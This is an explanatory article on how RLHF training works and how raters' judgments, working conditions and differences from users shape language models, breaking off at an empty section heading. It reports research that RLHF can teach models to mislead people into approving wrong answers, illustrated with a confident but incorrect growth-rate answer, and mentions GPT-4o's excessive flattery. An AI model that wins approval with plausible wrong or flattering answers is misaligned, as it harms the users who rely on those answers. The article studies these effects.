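# How people who train language models and people who use them affect each other

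## Who trains a model, who uses it, and how feedback links them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. It has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict which piece is likely to come next, but this skill does not make it a good assistant. After its first stage of training, a model may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often do the same. Developers therefore train the model further, in stages they call post-training. People's opinions of the model's answers have been a central part of post-training since about 2022. The best-known way of using those opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

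Developers, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, decide how the model should behave and write guidelines for it. Raters, often called annotators or labelers in the literature, judge the model's answers by these guidelines, and most are paid contractors. Users then ask the finished model for help with their own needs. Some also give feedback, perhaps without much thought, when they press a thumbs-down or pick one of two answers shown side by side. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers train future models on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

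The group of raters can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. The contractors mostly worked on requests that other people had written, so they had to infer what each writer wanted. The paper acknowledges that the resulting model follows the preferences of its raters and researchers rather than those of people in general. Buying such judgments has since become an industry. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks and much of the early data being discarded.

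### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

Ouyang and colleagues first had raters write demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts. They then trained the model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting model that could already follow instructions reasonably well.

The developers then sampled several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Ranking suits people because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A single ranking also gives many comparisons. Each rater saw between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairs, while a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record that a person judged one answer better than another.

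The developers then fitted a reward model to these labels. A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if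 the rater chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, at the average score of the raters' own demonstrations. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a pair is only better than the other one, and that both may be wrong. The formula also cannot distinguish a group of raters who all mildly prefer A from a group in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B.

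In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human labels enter at this point. Lambert gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer to it. π is the model in training, represented by the probability it gives each possible answer, and π_ref is the starting model, which stays frozen. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the answers that π produces, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The developers choose the number β, which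 sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. If an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under π_ref, its logarithm is about 3, so at β = 0.1 it needs an extra 0.3 points of reward to offset the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation, fitted to the kind of answers that raters saw. Its scores can be badly wrong for very different answers, and optimisation will find answers that it scores too highly. A larger β keeps the model's answers closer to the familiar kind but leaves less room to increase the reward.

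A small β can turn a moderate majority preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour towards every user. Suppose the starting model can produce only two answers, A and B, and writes them equally often, while raters prefer A 73% of the time. The model that maximises the objective writes A 73% of the time at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it writes B only about once in 22,000 attempts. Real training stops short of this exact optimum.

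Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference labels. DPO starts from the same formula and penalty.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its predecessor without this training, 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training optimises for raters' approval, which is also what this comparison measured, so the comparison alone cannot show that users were better off. But Ouyang and colleagues also counted invented facts in tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, such as summaries. The rate fell from 41% to 21%, so training on approval can also make answers more truthful.

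### What is good, what people approve and what the reward model predicts

Whether a higher score brings a benefit depends on how three quantities line up. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each of them a name. The oracle reward is what people truly want from the answer, such as correctness, which usually takes experts without a time limit to establish. The human reward is the judgment that developers collect in practice, typically from one person working against the clock. The proxy reward is the reward model's imitation of that judgment, which developers need because they cannot put a person in front of every answer that training produces. In plainer words, these are what is good for the user, what a person approves, and what the reward model predicts. (Good for the user is somewhat wider than correct, since a correct answer may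 still be of no use to the person who asked.)

An invented example shows how the three can differ. A shop owner has five years of sales growth figures: +40%, −30%, +35%, −25% and +10%. The owner wants the average yearly growth to project sales for a loan application. Answer A adds the figures, divides by five and gives 6%, in three friendly sentences. Answer B explains that growth compounds, multiplies the yearly factors, takes the fifth root and gives 1.8%. Answer B is right for this purpose because sales grew only about 9% in total over the five years.

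A rater has a few minutes to compare the two answers. The rater checks A's sum on a calculator, finds no error, and prefers A because it is shorter and clearer. Other raters have chosen similarly in similar cases, so the reward model scores A one point above B. Training makes answers like A more common. The owner eventually receives one, likes it, and presses thumbs-up. Growth of 6% a year compounds to 34% over the next five years, and the owner borrows on that basis. Answer A harms the owner despite scoring well on both approval and predicted approval.

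The reward model correctly predicted the rater's choice here, but the choice itself was the problem. More comparisons of the same kind would have made the prediction more precise without changing the owner's loan. They do help when a reward model predicts raters' judgments poorly. Wen and colleagues give a reason to worry more about undeserved approval than about a faulty reward model. If a bad answer scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model, a person can still recognise it as bad and reject it, but an answer that wins people's undeserved approval gets past that check too.

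### Reliance and its two failures

The shop owner was harmed only because they acted on the answer. Acting on or adopting a model's answer is called reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it agrees with them.

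Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, as the owner did. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, as an owner would by dismissing answer B as needlessly complicated. Following Schemmer and colleagues, the review defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

That definition requires more than a high rate of correct decisions. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without distinguishing good advice from bad. And if a person already had the right answer and the system agreed, the final decision doesn't show whether they relied on it. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore focus on disagreements between the participant and the system. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which leaves four informative cases.

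| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The first two rows give relative AI reliance, which is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. The last two give relative self-reliance, which is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both rates are high.

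Everyday use of a chat assistant does not fit this scheme well, since people often ask because they have no first answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader definition, relying on a model more than its capabilities warrant, which also covers handing over decisions that a person should have kept. The paper adds that a chat answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it harder to say when someone has "accepted a wrong answer". Even in a controlled experiment, the measured amount of reliance depends on the threshold researchers choose, so two studies that report different rates may have observed much the same behaviour. In one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants could move their own answer part of the way towards the model's. The share of trials counted as reliance was 79.7% under the loosest threshold,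 60.7% when researchers required a move of more than half the distance, and 32.7% under the strictest threshold.

### What human feedback still does in 2026

InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences. Developers now combine human judgment with other sources of reward.

Developers generally use a program to check a model's answers when that is possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes these verifiable rewards, in which a program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. The check takes almost no compute, returns the same score every time, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But according to the guide, most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way, so developers still use reward models trained on human preferences or labels for it.

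Rubrics now compete with reward models as a way to train models on tasks that have no automatic check. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, and an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human assessor, scores the answer on each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that this method extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference comparisons are the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists.

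The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a single model trained with a mixture of feedback sources. Rule-based programs checked logic, code and instruction-following, while model-based verifiers checked science and mathematics. An LLM judge graded research reports against a rubric. For tasks that could not be verified, the developers used a reward model trained on curated pairwise preferences.

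Human labels can also influence a model indirectly, through the automatic judges used to train it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for matching how people ranked pairs of answers. A developer could then use these models to train an assistant without new human ratings, and the original raters' preferences would still shape the result.

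Developers introduce preferences at different stages of training. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, learned first from verifiable rewards, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that its developers left preference-based training to the final stages, to improve the model's language. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used the opposite order, with training on about a million preference pairs followed by a short run on some 10,000 checkable prompts. Several 2026 models are harder to describe this way because, as Lambert reports, their developers train separate specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then distil them into one final model.

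Leading companies still pay people to compare answers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that much of the other human effort now goes into writing prompts and difficult tasks. Findings about human approval therefore apply most directly to requests for advice, explanation or a second opinion, where users are also least likely to have a way to test the answer.

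The people who train a language model and the people who use it influence each other in a loop. Developers write guidelines and raters apply them, and their judgments capture some qualities of an answer and miss others. Users may want something different from what the raters preferred. Training reinforces whatever the raters approved of, which can affect how confident the answers sound and how easily people notice errors. Users decide how far to rely on the answers, live with the outcomes, and may or may not learn from their mistakes. Their ratings, corrections and rephrased questions then reach the developers. Some developers use this feedback as training data, which trains the model to produce answers that users themselves approve of.

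## What raters do and what their judgments record

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and prompts, and on conversations with a person who works on the project. The leaked material shows in some detail how a rater judges a reply.

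### One rating task from start to finish

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt that a real person typed into ChatGPT, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor doesn't see the username but may see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which outlines what the user has asked for before and, in some cases, where they live.

The contractor reads the prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. They then critique several replies that ChatGPT generated and rate them from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, an account of the 404 Media investigation.

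Writing the summary first could change the rater's verdict. The shop owner, for example, wanted an average growth rate for a loan application. A rater who summarises this as "wants the average of five numbers" will probably favour the simple, wrong answer, while one who writes "wants to project future sales" is more likely to notice that growth compounds. The scores can also show that a rater thought both replies were poor, which a choice between them cannot.

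In its guide, OpenAI asks for replies that understand the user's intent, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors should mark down flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak", the stock phrasing of chatbots. They should also penalise claims to human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Some of these rules respond to past problems, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which drew criticism and which several lawsuits allege contributed to users' suicides.

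Contractors who follow the guide will sometimes give a low score to a reply that they or the user would have enjoyed, so a Project Lily score partly records how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave.

Although the guide mentions accuracy, contractors reportedly flag only obvious factual mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably evaluate accuracy separately. If so, a high score for a well-written reply with a hidden error might do little damage, because other labels could outweigh it. It would do more damage if OpenAI treated the score as a measure of overall quality. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* notes that the leaked materials do not identify the model OpenAI trains with these ratings.

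One contractor said the job pays more than $50 an hour, which The Insider describes as well above the usual rate for content moderation. The contractor also called the work "very rote" and said that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted each other. When guidelines change, labels that were correct under the old ones can become wrong. If contractors favor warm responses under one guideline and restrained responses under a later one, a reward model trained on both sets of labels learns a compromise that fits neither guideline, unless the developer discards or corrects the older labels.

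### What users know about the people reading their chats

The person who spoke to Cox doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Some of the leaked prompts support this, since their writers ask ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

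By default, OpenAI makes conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans eligible for review, but not those on Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Users can opt out, but their earlier conversations remain eligible. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After 404 Media published its story, OpenAI pointed to a web page that mentions that people may review content to improve the model. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old.

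Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched on a setting to help improve its models. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, compared providers' terms and found that all the providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users in the interface.

This lack of awareness is a privacy problem, but it probably makes the prompts more realistic, because people who think nobody is reading will ask about the things that actually trouble them. The raters do know what their judgments are for.

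### Time limits, training and pay

Many people who do this kind of work earn far less than the contractor on Project Lily. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the American union Communications Workers of America and the organisation TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Among workers whose employers gave them an estimated time for each task, more than half felt they often had too little time to do the task accurately. Asked about training, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately prepared for.

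The union campaigns for these workers, and its survey covers more than preference labelling; some respondents rate the quality of search results. The survey also records how accurate workers felt they were, and checking their work against correct answers might show higher or lower accuracy. Even so, 87% of respondents complained about training, and that is hard to dismiss because a rater who doesn't know a subject cannot reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

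A rater on Google's AI products told The Guardian, in a passage Casilli quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, that six months into her job the timer for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and score answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. She began to doubt the quality of her work and the reliability of the AI. In May 2023 a contractor for Appen, another supplier of data workers, had warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of work would make Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, "faulty" and "dangerous".

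A shorter time limit probably makes raters' labels depend more on an answer's appearance, including how assertively it is worded. Raters can take in tone, length and layout almost at a glance, but checking a date or a calculation takes minutes.

### Raters who let AI do the rating

Some contractors cope with the work by having a chatbot do it. For a second investigation, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. All three said reviewers are not allowed to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

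Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI's projects, confirmed that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Developers openly use LLM judges to score answers, and these cost much less than $50 an hour. Contractors are useful because their judgment is independent of a language model's. If many of them consult the same chatbot, its particular preferences enter the data repeatedly, and the developer can't separate them from human opinion.

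OpenAI's projects also employ people to check other contractors' work. According to an internal document, these checkers may not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues would appear in the written critique, so a contractor who asks a chatbot for the scores, waits a few minutes and writes the comments personally would be much harder to catch. It is therefore hard to tell from the dismissals how common the practice is, although one contractor claimed that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.

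Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor wondered how much difference this made, since hundreds of others also rate prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If one label in ten is random, A's share falls to 71% and the gap to about 0.89. If one label in ten is deliberately reversed, A's share falls to 68% and the gap to about 0.78.

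A few careless or hostile raters therefore shrink A's lead in the reward model's scores but leave A ahead. The calculation assumes that their errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more serious, because collecting more labels does not cancel them.

### Whether a label records a preference

Honest, careful raters can also produce labels that mean very little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without first checking whether the labels express preferences.

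Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Apparently they had no opinion but answered anyway. Later work showed that people also construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

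Ghafouri and colleagues propose several ways to check whether a label reflects a stable preference. A researcher can show a rater the same item on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the answers. The researcher can also compare the rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value. If the preference is stable, the rater's judgments should be consistent across all of these checks.

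Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Most RLHF datasets are unsuitable for such tests because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. They looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had rated, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

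By that standard, about 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater, however, was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both PRISM figures can be true only if raters with high rates contributed relatively few pairs. A rate based on a few pairs is not very reliable, so 20% is probably the more reliable figure.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought caused the change.

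| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One rater's scores for the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | 10, 50 and 100 for a standard reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
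| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A real view that is still forming | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

The table includes only cases in which a rater had already been inconsistent, so these counts don't show that most labels are empty. The sorting also depends on how the researchers read the content. They report that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their definition of a non-attitude, which depends partly on whether the content gives any plausible basis for a preference.

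The PluriHarms test examined how wording affects raters' scores. It used three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two requests as the same dangerous content, but a non-expert could reasonably read the second as an engineering question. In that case, the difference in scores would reflect the rater's lack of knowledge rather than an unstable opinion.

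### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so their inconsistency mattered more than random inconsistency, which tends to average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

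The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift in mean ratings from filtering, but the detailed analysis gives it as the difference between the two halves. If each half supplied about as many ratings, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Some of the reversed verdicts could also be due to chance, because a few votes decide a borderline prompt, so removing any group of raters would change some results.

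The scale may explain part of the pattern. A strict rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to differ by 15 points and will look consistent whatever they think. More lenient raters use the middle of the scale, where scores have more room to vary. A consistent rater may also be inaccurate, since a person can reliably apply a mistaken view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

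They also found no easy way to screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation.

Developers might reply that a reward model can still learn from unstable preferences. If a person chooses A in 75% of contexts, the model can learn a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that similar numbers also come from people with no preference at all, and from people whose choices follow features that the model should not learn, such as the order of the answers.

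Both datasets contain scores for single items, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which limits how far the results apply to it. A rater in a generous mood may add 20 points to every score without changing which answer scores highest. Project Lily falls between the two because contractors assign scores but see several replies to the same prompt. The paper acknowledges that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract quality, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Its warning applies most directly to questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

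Repeating questions to raters does not show whether they understand a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both may answer consistently. Their disagreement can look like a conflict of values between groups when clearer instructions would have resolved it. The intent summaries in Project Lily could help because they show what each contractor thought the user needed.

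### Whether strain or mood could shift the labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's condition while working, including mood and attention, may also affect the label. They suggest that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might rate a reply that comforts the user at length above one that comforts briefly and then gives advice.

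Their model shows how such a change could survive averaging. Let p₀ be the normal probability that a rater prefers answer A, f the fraction of labels that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The average probability across all labels is then:

p₀ + f · δ

If raters normally split evenly between A and B, but a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer A, then the share of labels preferring A rises from 50% to 53%. The reward gap between A and B rises from zero to about 0.12. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of 53% more precise.

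Training with a small β enlarges this difference, just as it enlarges a real majority preference. At the optimum, changing the reward gap multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(change/β). So at β = 0.1, a model that would otherwise have written A and B equally often writes A about 77% of the time. The inputs here are illustrative.

The judgments of raters who share an employer, schedule and supply of disturbing material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not increase the average bias, but it makes it harder to detect. Raters under the same strain may agree because of that strain, yet developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality.

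The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Psychological research suggests that people use their feelings as information when they judge things. Reporting on content moderators documents repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference raters is limited. Public sources do not show how often the same people work as both moderators and preference raters, or whether strain from moderation affects later preference labels.

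The most direct test would follow individual raters and see whether their preference for validating answers grows as they read more distressing material. Only developers and their suppliers have the necessary records. Outsiders can check whether finished models are unusually validating in conversations about distress, but a company may have trained for that deliberately. Even with rater-level data, changes to the guidelines would complicate the test, because a shift in labels that coincided with a new instruction about warmth could come from the instruction rather than the raters' mood.

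### How people behave when they know they are training an AI

There is better evidence that raters are also influenced by knowing an AI will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on this using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

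In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) randomly assigned 213 participants to a training group or a control group. Everyone responded to 24 offers of a share of $10, half supposedly from people and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those up to $3 as unfair. The training group learned that an AI would be trained on their responses and that they would meet it in a later session. A webcam icon and a short message reminded them of this during the game.

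The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated fair offers alike. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round as a bonus, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The result shows that people will change their choices to influence an AI when doing so is cheap. It is also cheap for paid raters, who earn the same whichever answer they prefer.

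Participants might have rejected low offers so that the AI would offer them more when they met it later. The researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would face the AI, and they still rejected low offers. The researchers also removed the webcam icon, in case people were reacting to the feeling of being watched. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

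The change also outlasted the training. When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained one in the first session, which lasted only about five minutes, continued to play as they had before. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit. The motive is less clear, because they did not ask participants for their reasons. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about future consequences.

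Rejecting a split of $10 is very different from comparing two explanations of a tax rule, and the experiments do not show how large the effect would be in preference labelling. But they undermine the assumption that people who know they are training an AI will choose as they usually do. For example, a rater who likes quick, blunt advice might choose the more careful answer for a system that millions of people will use.

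This makes the label a worse prediction of what the rater would choose for themselves, but it may make the label a better guide to how they think an assistant should behave, so whether it is a problem depends on what the developer wants from the label. Contractors make roughly the second kind of judgment when they apply Project Lily's rules against flattery. Treiman gives the example of people who drive with special care while training a self-driving car. The car might learn to stop at every yellow light, which could be dangerous in a city where the drivers behind it expect it to continue.

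The lasting effect also makes it harder for developers to compare raters' labels with their ordinary preferences. Experienced raters may only answer from habits they formed on the job when asked what they would choose for themselves. It would be safer to ask raters before they begin, or to ask people who have never done the work.

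## Whether raters' judgments match those of users

A rater who chooses honestly, carefully and consistently may still pick a different answer from the one the user would want. Raters have to guess what the writer of the prompt wanted, and as a group they may differ from users in their needs, values and expertise. Reading prompts more closely might improve their guesses, but it would not change who the raters are.

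### Guessing what someone else wanted

Testing how well outsiders can judge a user's satisfaction requires ratings of the same conversation from the user and from people who only read it. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected both for *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Over 45 days, 51 university students and staff asked a search assistant their own questions in a chat window. Other people played the assistant, searching the web and writing the replies. After each dialogue, the user rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Teams of three assessors later read transcripts and rated the dialogues, trying to take the user's perspective.

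When all three assessors agreed on whether a dialogue was satisfactory (a grade of 3 or 4), the user agreed with them 91% of the time. When the assessors split two to one, a majority vote, which is a common way to settle such splits, would have contradicted the user's judgment 36% of the time.

Chu and colleagues then asked the assessors to reconsider the cases on which they disagreed, first alone, then after seeing each other's grades, and finally in a discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on whole dialogues rose from −0.13 to 0.40 after the two revisions and to 0.96 after the discussion. But their median grade exactly matched the user's in 33% of dialogues at the start, 36% after the revisions and fewer than 40% after the discussion. The assessors had mostly learned to agree with each other, so high agreement between raters is weak evidence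 that they understand the user.

Users' and raters' grades differed by at least two in 33 dialogues, and the user gave the lower grade in 29 of these. Users most often complained that replies were too short to be useful, though some found them too long. Two users complained that the assistant was slow, which a person reading the finished transcript would not have noticed.

The assessors agreed with users more often on comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on, than on exact grades. When a user had graded two dialogues differently, the assessors' original grades ranked them in the same order as the user's 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the three assessors' opinions. The two revisions did not improve this. However, these comparisons were between whole dialogues about different questions, while a preference label usually compares two answers to the same question.

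*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with language models. Crowd workers talked to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 about either an emotional experience or a set topic, such as the piano, and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations as if they were the user. The correlation between the users' and outsiders' ratings was 0.35 for set topics and 0.14 for emotional experiences. The second figure is too low to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of 50. One user who told the system about an upcoming move gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

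The outsiders also disagreed a lot among themselves, which alone would lower the correlations. But feelings are plausibly harder to judge from outside than facts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, a 2025 study, provides similar evidence. Outsiders labelled the emotions in people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a similar scale.

Averaging several raters' scores gives a more stable estimate of a user's opinion. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and rated them from the point of view of the person seeking a film. The researchers estimated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between the dialogues. For satisfaction, this share was 0.30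 with one rater and 0.69 with the average of about five. For how human the recommender seemed, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.41. The film seekers gave no ratings in this study, so a stable average could still misrepresent their views.

Disagreement between raters limits how often they can be right. Annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. Leaving out ties, pairs of annotators agreed 65% of the time. When two annotators disagree, only one can match the user, so their average accuracy could not exceed about 83%. It could be far lower, because two annotators who agree can both be wrong. Users' own choices also vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their choices between answers three days later picked the same side 68% of the time.

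A prompt may leave out some of what the user wants. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave AI agents 74 web tasks, either in the original wording or as one of 44 simulated people would phrase them. The agents met 69% of the tasks' requirements with the original wording and 44% with the simulated users' requests. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user had asked it to, for example so that they could approve a message before it was sent, and the automatic check wrongly counted this as a failure. A rater with a fixed idea of a complete answer could make the same mistake.

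### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

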